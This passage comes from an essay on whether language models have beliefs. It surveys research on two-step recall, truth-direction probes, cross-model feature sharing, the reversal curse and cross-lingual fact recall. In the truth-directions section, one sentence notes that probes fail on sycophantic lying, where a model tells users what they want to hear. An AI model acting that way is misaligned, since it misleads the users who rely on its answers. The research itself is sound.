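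They also point out that if a model has stored the answer to a two-step question separately, editing one of the underlying facts won't change that answer. This could explain some of the missing ripple effects after ROME edits.

Correct answers to two-step questions are weak evidence of two-step recall for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because that country often appears in texts about her or about the Olympics, without retrieving her year of birth. The paper argues that a fair test must exclude such cases.

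### Facts learned in separate documents

Researchers can rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", a fictional city. They trained four models on 30 wordings of each fact, always keeping the two facts of a pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on two-step questions with answers. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs with questions of the form "Where was Russ's spouse born?"

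The models recalled the single facts perfectly. When they could write out the intermediate step, they also did well on the two-step questions. But when they had to answer immediately, all four, including GPT-4o, performed at chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and both gave the right city hardly more probability than a random one, so there was no sign that they combined the two facts even weakly.

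The order of the layers doesn't seem to fully explain this failure. A model that retrieves Hay in layer 20 can't then look up a fact about her stored in layer 10, but if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, and the model still failed.

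They suspect instead that the model learns Hay as an output when it learns whom Russ married, but needs her as an input to retrieve her birthplace. Clouseau's linear memory has this limitation in a simple form. Its keys have four numbers and its values have two, so it can't use a retrieved value as the next key unless something converts it. Writing "Hay" as a token solves the problem because the name then becomes part of the model's input.

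Models did better when one of the two facts was real. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 17 sets of facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned some facts about Scala, including who created it. It correctly answered over 99% of questions about the new facts, about 65% of those about the real ones, and about 20% of the two-step questions. That 20% is roughly a third of what we would expect if the model had always combined the facts it could recall. Balesni and colleagues don't know why the model can sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one but fails with two invented facts. Perhaps ordinary training had already trained it to use a retrieved "Scala" as an input, but not a retrieved "Hay".

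This result is in one way better evidence than the Dallas experiment, because we don't need to look inside the model to know which stored facts contributed. No document in the model's training connected Nadia with the creator of Scala, so when the model names him more often than chance, the stored facts about Nadia and about Scala must both have contributed. But these facts are two steps in one route, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can use one sufficient fact and leave another unused. To test that, we could also teach the model directly who created Nadia's favourite language, then measure how much each route contributes.

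The failure with two invented facts raises a different problem for belief, because propositional modularity requires beliefs to cause other beliefs. These facts do so only when the model writes down the intermediate step or has already seen them together. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in one training document, or in the prompt, the models could answer some two-step questions immediately. They suggest that a shared document can teach a direct association between Russ and Showing. If so, the association may be the kind of shortcut that connects Dallas with Austin.

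The question was still open in 2026. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them, and cites evidence that a model often retrieves the right intermediate item but doesn't use it in higher layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) asks whether models take the steps in layer order. Many of the figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap may shrink in larger models.

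### Answers from several partial contributions

Even the answer to a one-step question can have several sources. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. A transformer computes a score for each possible next token by applying an approximately linear step to the final residual stream. The stream is a sum that includes the output of every attention head and MLP block, so each of them adds its own amount to every score.

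They found four mechanisms that contribute to the right answer:

- Subject heads draw on "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Rome and Italy.
- Relation heads draw on "country of" and promote many countries, regardless of the building.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLP blocks at the end of the prompt promote many countries, with no preference for the right one.

Most of these mechanisms would not reliably produce the right answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, so the network outputs "true", and −0.5 for 9, so it outputs "false". For 12, removing either part would change the answer. Unlike Clouseau's two beliefs, each of which was sufficient, these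 parts produce the answer only together.

When the mechanisms contribute unequally, we can say how much each contributed, but the amounts depend on what we compare the answer with. Suppose the mechanisms contribute the following invented scores.

| Possible answer | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Information about the Colosseum supplies 60% of Italy's score, all of Italy's lead over Spain, and none of its lead over Rome. So the explanation of why the model answered "Italy" depends on whether we are comparing Italy with Spain or with Rome. Everyday explanations often depend on the comparison too. Alice's wish to see her assistant may explain why she went to the office instead of the library, but not why she went today instead of tomorrow.

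The subject heads are also less selective than common sense would suggest. When the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still promoted "basketball". The information about his sport was active despite being irrelevant, but it didn't determine the answer because other mechanisms promoted countries more strongly. Such a model selects the right fact partly by outweighing irrelevant ones instead of keeping them inactive.

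We should be cautious about how far this applies. Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of handwritten prompts, counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most probable, and measured only direct contributions to the scores. The relation heads also supply something like the information that the answer should be a country, rather than a second belief about the Colosseum. In the Dallas case, by contrast, the two routes use different stored associations, so measuring their contributions would give a graded answer to the question we asked about Clouseau.

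The graded version of the selective-activity test should therefore require that a belief can contribute a lot on one occasion and very little on another, even though it is relevant both times. Attribution graphs and additive scores can measure this, but the experiments with Haiku and Pythia do not show that it happens.

### From activations back to weights

The Texas features are active only while Haiku processes a prompt that involves Texas, so the 1990 paper's objection to treating activation patterns as standing beliefs applies to them. At most, they are part of something like an occurrent belief. They also represent Texas, not a proposition about it. If anything in the graph corresponds to the belief that Austin is the capital of Texas, it is the way the Texas and capital features together promote "Austin".

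Those connections are a better place to look for something lasting. In the formula for an attribution graph, a_s changes from moment to moment, but part of w_s→t is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a virtual weight. It comes from the direct path between two features through the residual stream, and it persists even when neither feature is active, though it contributes nothing while the first feature is inactive. The 1990 paper identified no way for dispositions that rest on the same weights to act separately. A lasting connection whose contribution varies from prompt to prompt is the kind of thing it treated as missing.

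But this only partly answers the objection, because virtual weights belong to the stand-in, not to Haiku. They also leave out effects that pass through attention heads, which vary with the prompt. Because millions of features share the residual stream, many pairs have large virtual weights but are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections to a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. If we counted every strong connection as a stored belief, we would credit the model with many beliefs that never affect what it does.

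They can remove much of the interference by giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together, which makes the list for games much easier to interpret. But the corrected list depends on the model's behavior over many texts as well as its weights, and it can miss connections through which one feature suppresses another. The method worked best for two-digit addition, where they could restrict the analysis to a small set of features and check every problem. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 had a lasting connection to features for sums that end in 5.

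A stronger test would combine tracing with editing. Researchers could trace Haiku's answer about Dallas to the connection between Texas and Austin, find the weights that produce that connection, and change only those. If Haiku then named a different capital for Texas, and the two-step contribution to the Dallas answer changed too, the same lasting state would be responsible for both. Haiku might still answer "Austin" to the question about Dallas, because the edit would leave the direct route intact.

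## Truth directions: do models that share a belief share a feature?

Propositional modularity also requires beliefs to have meaning, and the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represent only a place. Other researchers have looked for something closer to a claim by checking whether a model's activations differ between true and false statements. Their results are also relevant to the common-kind test, since we can check whether this difference takes the same form in separately trained models.

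### Information and use

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) finds that most theories of how inner states get their meaning rely on information, use, or both. A state carries information about something if the state varies with that thing, and the system uses the state if the state drives behaviour that suits what it represents.

Some activations in language models seem to meet both conditions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. Simple classifiers could use its activations to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers adds that when researchers changed the activations for one square from black to white, the model made moves that suited the altered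 board. This intervention matters because, as Millière and Buckner point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), reading information from activations does not show that the model relies on it.

"There is a black tile on e4" is a proposition, so this model had states with the right kind of meaning. But those states concerned the game in progress and lasted only while the model was processing it. Goldstein and Levinstein's claim is about activations in general, which they distinguish from the weights. So their evidence supports meaningful occurrent states but doesn't settle whether models have standing beliefs.

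### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a classifier that takes one weighted sum of a model's activations. If h is the residual stream at the last token of a statement, the probe's score is

s = w · h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_d h_d,

and it labels the statement true if s is above some threshold. The list of numbers w defines a direction in the space of activations. If true statements score higher than false ones, people call it a truth direction.

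To train a probe, researchers collect statements that everyone agrees are true, such as "Paris is the capital of France", or false, such as "Penguins can fly". They run each one through the model and save h. The simplest choice of w is the average h for the true statements minus the average h for the false ones. They then test the probe on statements they held back.

The mean difference is the simplest probe, but often not the most accurate. Suppose h has two numbers, and both are higher by 2 on average for true statements, so the mean difference is (2, 2). Among statements with the same truth value, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. The second number is a weak indicator of truth because it varies so much for other reasons. Dividing each difference by the corresponding variance gives the probe (2, 0.02), which relies almost entirely on the first number.

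Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions with different amounts of this correction in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion weights. They trained separate probes for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in reviews. Given one positive and one negative example at random, the best probes scored the positive one higher 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference.

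A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers given only a statement's wording. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the wording classifier was right 49% of the time and the probes 97%, which is good evidence that the probes detected more than wording. But when the training statements all said "larger than" and the test statements all said "smaller than", the wording classifier got every answer wrong, and the probes got 7% right in a model with 13 billion weights and 55% in one with 70 billion. A probe that detected whether the first number was larger would also get the "smaller than" statements wrong, so the smaller model's probe was probably detecting something close to that.

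### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to work out its output. They propose four standards, which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the tag is usually right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
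- Coherence: the tags are logically consistent, stay the same when the wording changes, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the tag works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the tag in the way it would rely on a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on almost any list of undisputed statements. In earlier work, they tested probes that other researchers had trained on a list without negations. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

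Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these standards to the residual stream and to single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probe directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on diverse data found consistent directions across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. They conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play roughly the causal role of a belief.

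How much the moderate coherence result matters depends on what causes the inconsistencies. Lewis had inconsistent beliefs about Princeton, but they varied with the situation in a regular way. If merely rewording a sentence changes its tag, we have less reason to think the tag records what the model takes to be true. Some of the failures may come from weaker models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that not all models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation.

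The evidence on uniformity is also mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained separately on seven datasets had nearly perpendicular directions and did not transfer between tasks. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three others, where 0.5 is chance. Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth raised the score by about 30 percentage points for one Qwen model, but by at most about 5 for the much weaker GPT-2 models.

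If a probe trained on several subjects also works on a subject left out of its training, it has probably found something the subjects share. Success on the training subjects alone doesn't show this. Suppose a model marks truth along (1, 0, 0) for geography and along (0, 1, 0) for biology. A probe along (1, 1, 0) works for both, although they share no truth direction. But if the model marks truth along (0, 0, 1) for history, this probe does no better than chance there.

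*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general and subject-specific truth directions, which would explain both kinds of result. Even the probes that worked broadly failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts and broke down when a model had to compute intermediate results. This limit matters less here than it would in a study of reasoning, because recalled facts are the closest thing to standing beliefs.

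The direction that most accurately separates true from false statements can also differ from the one that most changes a model's answers. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probes changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. The example with two numbers suggests why. True statements raise both numbers, but adding the best probe's direction to the activations raises almost only the first. This is compatible with Mendozza and Søgaard's result, since a weaker effect can still be reliable. But anyone who claims to have found *the* truth tag should show that one direction does well on both accuracy and effect on answers.

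### A marker for truth does not store truths

Network A has a truth direction by design, because its output unit is a linear probe on the four hidden activations, followed by a squashing function. But nobody would look for ten separate beliefs in the four weights leading to that unit.

A truth direction in a language model doesn't store separate beliefs either. In the formula for the score, w is the same for every statement, so it cannot contain the information that dogs have fur and fish do not. That information must be in the weights that turn each sentence into its own h. Reversing w would reverse the classification of every statement, so it could not model Henry forgetting only about his keys.

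The direction therefore supplies at most the attitude of taking something to be true, which all beliefs share, while the sentence in the prompt supplies the content. The score also exists only while the model processes that sentence, so the 1990 objection to identifying activation patterns with standing beliefs applies here too. Likewise, a probe that works on a single attention head locates a marker, but the head need not contain the facts it marks.

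Such a marker is still useful for measuring whether a belief has changed, and Slocum and colleagues used one this way to check the facts they had implanted.

A model can also mark several propositions as true or false at once. Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, studied sentences that join two claims with "and". They could read the truth value of each claim separately from that of the whole sentence, and could change the truth value of the whole by intervening on one claim. This looks like two occurrent states with separate contents and separate effects. But both claims were in the prompt, so the result does not show that a model can select one stored belief and leave another inactive.

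### Concepts and propositional attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to propositions. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition, we still need to know whether the system holds it as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

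Most work with sparse autoencoders concerns concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-encodes a model's activations in a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations from them. These units are features of the same general kind as those in attribution graphs. Chalmers describes a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million units, about 100 of which were active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

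A model can represent too many propositions for each to have a feature like this. With 10,000 people and 100 relations, such as arresting and marrying, we can form 10 billion propositions about who did what to whom, about 300 times the number of units in the autoencoder. Giving each person and each relation its own feature would take only 10,100 features. But then "the policeman arrested the hippie" and "the hippie arrested the policeman" may activate the same features, so something else has to record which person did the arresting.

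Chalmers allows that some features may correspond to propositions, such as one that is active when computer code is unsafe. He also describes work by Feng and colleagues on the problem of combination. They read names and countries from a model's activations, then used another probe to determine which name went with which country, so they could recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. As with the Othello board, this information came from the model's input.

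### Mapping one model onto another

In their 1990 paper, Ramsey and colleagues claimed that networks that share a belief have no projectable feature in common, but they did not try translating between their networks before looking for one.

Sadeghi and Becker did this for their three language models. They ran 12,800 neutral texts through each pair of models and fitted a linear map that estimates one model's activations from the other's. Suppose M and b turn Qwen's activations into estimates of Llama's:

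h_Llama ≈ M h_Qwen + b.

Llama's truth probe then gives Qwen's state the score

w · (M h_Qwen + b) = (Mᵀ w) · h_Qwen + a constant.

So Mᵀw is a truth probe for Qwen, made without labeling any of Qwen's statements as true or false. Across all pairs of models, and for both truthfulness and sentiment, the translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.97, a translated probe that kept 85% would score 0.90. On a scale that corrects for scores near the maximum, they kept 65% to 79%. Translated steering directions did worse in 11 of the 12 cases, so directions for reading these properties transfer between models better than directions for changing them.

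This is projectability in the relevant sense, since what we learn from one network carries over to others. The models are probably similar partly because they were trained on similar texts. That doesn't disqualify the shared feature, because people who share the belief that dogs have fur have usually met similar dogs too.

Comparing lists of features is harder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values shared about 30% of their features. So two models may be alike even if separate autoencoders find different features in them.

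One solution is to use a single list of features for several models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained such a list for four small models from different developers, giving each model its own mapping into and out of the shared features. The shared list explained 96.6% as much of the variance in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did. The features active in one model could also reconstruct 73% to 79% of the variance in another. Some of this agreement arises because training rewarded such reconstructions. Ognev and colleagues claim only that these models *can* share a list of features.

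*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar list with 32 features active at a time. On the same input, two models typically shared about 24 of the 32, even when the list had been trained without one of them. Its examples are features for concepts, namely cardinal numbers and nationalities.

Researchers also disagree about the broader question of whether models converge as they improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models approach one shared representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the evidence came from measures that give larger models higher scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. After a correction, different models still tended to place the same items near each other, but there was little sign that their overall geometry was converging. In *From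 Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can remove evidence of convergence, so the question remains open.

The common-kind test doesn't depend on whether the distances between sentences match across models. Two models could share a truth direction even if these distances differ, because a linear map can stretch the space. And even if every sentence had the same neighbours in both models, that would not show a shared belief, since "Dogs have fur" may be close to "Dogs have gills" in both just because both sentences are about dogs.

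### A shared kind for one belief

Two models can share a truth direction and still disagree about where the Eiffel Tower is. Sadeghi and Becker found a case like this when they trained probes to detect questions that a model could not answer correctly. The probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance when translated into another model. But the models overlapped only moderately in which questions they could not answer correctly, with an agreement score of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

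The shared truth direction gives us a kind for believing in general, and the shared features give us kinds for concepts such as nationality, but neither gives us a kind for the belief that dogs have fur. We could try to combine them into one. When a model that has this belief reads "Dogs have fur", it should activate the shared features for dogs and fur, connect them in the right way, and represent the sentence on the true side of the shared direction. A model that lacks the belief should fail at the last step. This describes a disposition, much as the equation W k_1 = v_1 did for Clouseau's linear memories, but the common-kind test allows dispositions.

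Researchers could test whether models that share a particular belief also share a feature. They could train many copies of several different models and teach only half of the copies where Henry's keys are. They could then train a classifier to recognize, from the activations of one kind of model, which copies had learned the fact, and translate the classifier to the other kinds. If it still worked, the copies that had learned the fact would share a projectable feature that belonged to this one belief.

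## Facts that one question reaches and another does not

In 2023, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but when researchers asked it who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it did not name Tom Cruise. Jack had the same trouble with Beatrice Ogden and apartment 23-H. A theory of fragments might explain both cases by saying that one question brings a body of information into use and the other does not. A simpler explanation is that the memory holds an association from son to mother but not from mother to son.

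### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name the child from the parent, allowing ten attempts, and it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs.

This comparison is uneven because the list includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. GPT-4's training may also have led it to avoid questions about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry. People would probably do badly too, since most texts about the Pfeiffer family start from the famous son.

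To control which facts a model had been trained on, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 further on short sentences about them. One set of 30 facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another set put the description first, and a third gave its facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer.

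| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For facts stated with the name first, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one, so there was no sign of even a weak link in the other direction. But models could easily reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt, so they could make the inference but failed when they had to recall the fact from their weights.

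Clouseau's linear memory has the same limitation. Its weights map the key for the train to the code for "out of service", but they don't map that code back to the train. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves something similar for a simplified language model. One block of the model's weights holds the forward facts and another would hold their reversals, but training on forward sentences alone leaves the second block at zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training a model to predict the next word in "A is B" does not directly train it to predict A from B.

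### What other kinds of training change

If models fail at reversals because of what they are trained to predict, training them differently should help, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversals.

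Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a model from 2025, on reversed questions about invented celebrities. After ordinary training, it still scored close to 0%. They then preceded each complete training sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, so that the model had to fill the gaps from what came later. This raised its score to 45.0%. BERT-Large, an older model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, reached 86.4%. But both models scored 0% if the training never blanked out the name that the reversed question would ask for.

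Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' activations when answering the forward and reversed questions. These stayed far apart. A linear classifier could not distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reversal from the difference between that fact and another one. For Gemma, this held even when the other fact was entirely unrelated. The models seemed to have stored two entries, although a linear test might have missed a more complicated link between them.

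The worry in the 1990 argument was that a network blends its information too thoroughly to hold separate beliefs. The reversal curse suggests that some of a language model's storage is divided more finely than beliefs are. Someone who believes that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can use that one belief to answer questions about either, whereas the model seems to need two associations, each of which it can have without the other. This fits the finding that ROME's edits work in only one direction. It also means that a newer model could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because its training text gave the fact in that order, rather than because it had overcome the reversal curse.

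### Recall in one language and not another

A cue for a fragment should bring up many facts at once. The language of a question is a better candidate than Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name, because it could affect everything a model learned in that language.

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models had probably read in only one language. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of twelve languages, wrote 384 questions about them and translated each question into the other eleven. For example, they asked who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had a Wikipedia article only in German.

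Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in the original language, it also answered 65.0% correctly in other languages. GPT-4o's figure was 67.0%. Gemini's figure was lowest from Portuguese to Japanese (23.5%) and highest from German to Indonesian (100%), though only 16 questions came from German. Results were better between languages that share a script. Larger Qwen 2.5 models got more facts right, but beyond about 14 billion weights they were not much better at getting the same facts right in other languages.

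The problem also affects newer models. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly in both the original language and another one about 51% of the time. Some of the shortfall comes from questions the models got wrong in the original language.

Piratla and colleagues doubt that facts a model learns in one language are inaccessible in another. If they were, the model's answers in the other language should be guesses unrelated to the truth. If the facts are instead weakly accessible, the answers should scatter around the right one. One of their questions asks when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organization, was founded. We can put Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers in an access table, next to what we would expect if facts learned in Hindi were inaccessible in other languages.

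| Question | Information available to the model | Prediction of a sealed Hindi store |
|---|---|---|
| In Hindi | 1992, with high confidence | 1992, with high confidence |
| In another language, such as Hebrew | A spread of years centred near 1992, so that single answers are often wrong | Guesses unrelated to 1992 |

Elga and Rayo's later access table, which puts degrees of confidence in each row, suits this fact better than their earlier one, because the model does not simply lack the date in Hebrew. But one such question is weak evidence, since anyone guessing when an Indian sports organization began might say the late twentieth century.

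Piratla and colleagues drew broader evidence from pooling ten answers per question. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the pooled answers in the original language and in the others were as close in meaning as differently worded correct answers are. They measured closeness using another model's numerical summaries of the answers, which may not reliably separate 1986 from 1992. They therefore also checked for exact matches on questions about years, and found that answers matched across languages more often when the model was confident in the original language. That fits their account, but the model may also be confident about a fact because the fact appeared in several languages in its training data.

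Much of the difficulty seems to come from recognizing names. When Piratla and colleagues kept the original spelling of names in translated questions, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) suggests how this could happen. It describes models that first retrieve a fact through English-centred steps and then translate the answer, and finds failures at both stages. *PolyFact* (2026) cites several studies that also trace such gaps to translation into and out of a shared representation, not necessarily to missing knowledge.

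### Facts learned twice

A model that gives the same fact in two languages may have learned it separately in each. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They trained a small English model further on Persian, and for one version they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of the people, places and other subjects they would ask about. They then tested 500 facts, with five possible answers each. The table shows, of the facts each model got right in English, how many it also got right in Persian.

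| Persian training text | Also right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All sentences about the subjects deleted | 39.9% |
| A similar amount of other text deleted | 61.6% |
| Nothing deleted | 59.7% |

Training on the full Persian text raised the figure by about 32 points, but the gain fell to about 12 points when the model had to rely on what it had read in English. So most of the apparent sharing came from reading about the subjects in Persian. The model had only 572 million weights, and a larger one might share more.

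Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory allows for copies of this kind, but two copies do not by themselves amount to two fragments. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), bilingual people also recall a fact best in the language in which they learned it, though they can usually recall it in their other language.

### One-way associations or fragments?

A fragment combines the information within it, stays apart from other information, and comes into use under certain cues. The reversal curse shows almost none of these features. The same GPT-3 model held some facts that it could recall only from a name and others that it could recall only from a description, so asking by name did not make one body of information available and another unavailable. Each fact had its own cue, as Norby suspected of human memory. One-way associations explain the scores,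 and positing fragments adds nothing to the explanation.

Asking the same question in different languages gives a closer example of a fact that one question reaches and another does not. Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash carried over 62.3% of its answers between languages without help, 64.4% with a general hint to use knowledge from another language, and 70.0% when the prompt named the original language. Naming the language may have cued the model to use a particular body of information. But it also gives a clue to the answer, since a German name becomes a better guess if the prompt mentions German, whether or not the cue has brought a belief fragment into use.

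The separation is also only partial, because most answers carry over. These studies tested one fact at a time, so they cannot show whether a model combines two facts more readily when it learned both in the same language. Researchers could test this with two-step questions in Hindi. Some questions would need two facts that the model read only in Hindi, and others would need one fact from Hindi and one from Hebrew. The model would have to be able to recall each fact on its own in Hindi, or a failure would show only that one of the facts was missing.

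In the closest existing result, from Balesni and colleagues, models combined two invented facts only if both had appeared in the same training document. We would expect this if a training document worked like one of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's headings, but a direct association between Russ and Showing explains it equally well. Balesni and colleagues always put the two facts in the order needed to answer the question, because otherwise the reversal curse would have prevented even that association.

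### Two bodies of fact in the same weights

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) show that a network can keep facts apart by language even when all its weights serve every language. They trained many small transformers, typically with about 2 million weights, on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. The facts came in two artificial languages that shared no words except names, cities and years. They reserved no weights for either language.

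Every model learned to answer over 99% of questions correctly in the language it had been trained on the fact in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across models. Early in training, the models that would later do badly in the other language had activations that were more similar for different facts in the same language than for the same fact in different languages. In the models that would do well, the activations for a fact were much the same in both languages.

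Blum and colleagues found that a model tends to separate two languages if they are easy to tell apart and knowing the language helps it guess the answer, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities. When they added facts that evened out how often each answer appeared in each language, recall across languages improved, even if no fact appeared in both. One model answered questions about years perfectly across languages, but not questions about cities. So this separation need not put everything learned in one language into a single fragment.

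A memory with two weights shows how the same weights can keep answers apart. Lewis's town again uses 1 for east–west and 2 for north–south. Suppose that a question about Nassau Street puts (1, 1) on the inputs when he is on foot and (1, −1) when he is on the train. To store east–west for the first and north–south for the second, we add up the products of answers and keys and divide by 2, the squared length of each key:

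W = [1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1)] / 2 = (1.5, −0.5).

When Lewis is on foot, the memory gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and when he is on the train it gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. These answers contradict each other, and both weights help to store each one. If Lewis learns on foot that the street runs northeast–southwest, the weights become (1.75, 0.25). The answer on foot is now 1.5, and the answer on the train is still 2.

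The method extends to any number of facts. We write the pattern for each question twice, and let the cue reverse every sign in the second copy. If k and k′ are the patterns for any two questions, the overlap between one asked on foot and the other asked on the train is

k · k′ − k · k′ = 0.

The cue therefore separates everything stored on foot from everything stored on the train, while questions under the same cue still overlap as usual. Shared weights do not rule out belief fragments, because different cues can select different keys to the same store.

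The separation can also be partial. If all the numbers in a key have the same size and the cue reverses the sign of only one in four, the old and new keys overlap by half, and the memory returns the stored answer at half strength. Such weak recall could produce the scattered answers about Kreeda Bharti. Storage would then range from sealed to fully shared, and could differ from fact to fact within one model. But recall alone does not combine anything, so later parts of the network would have to draw conclusions from what each cue retrieves.

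### Training on conflicting claims

Unlike Lewis's fragments, facts from different languages seldom contradict each other. Conflicting claims make a better test, because we can tell from the answer which claim the model used.

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models pairs of Wikipedia articles, one in English and one in another language, and varied only the language of the question. When just one article contained the answer, the models generally used it whatever language the question was in. When the researchers altered the English article to contradict the other, the models strongly favored the article in the question's language. The language of a question can therefore affect which of two conflicting claims a model uses, even when the model can access both. However, the experiment tested claims in the prompt rather than claims stored in the model's weights.

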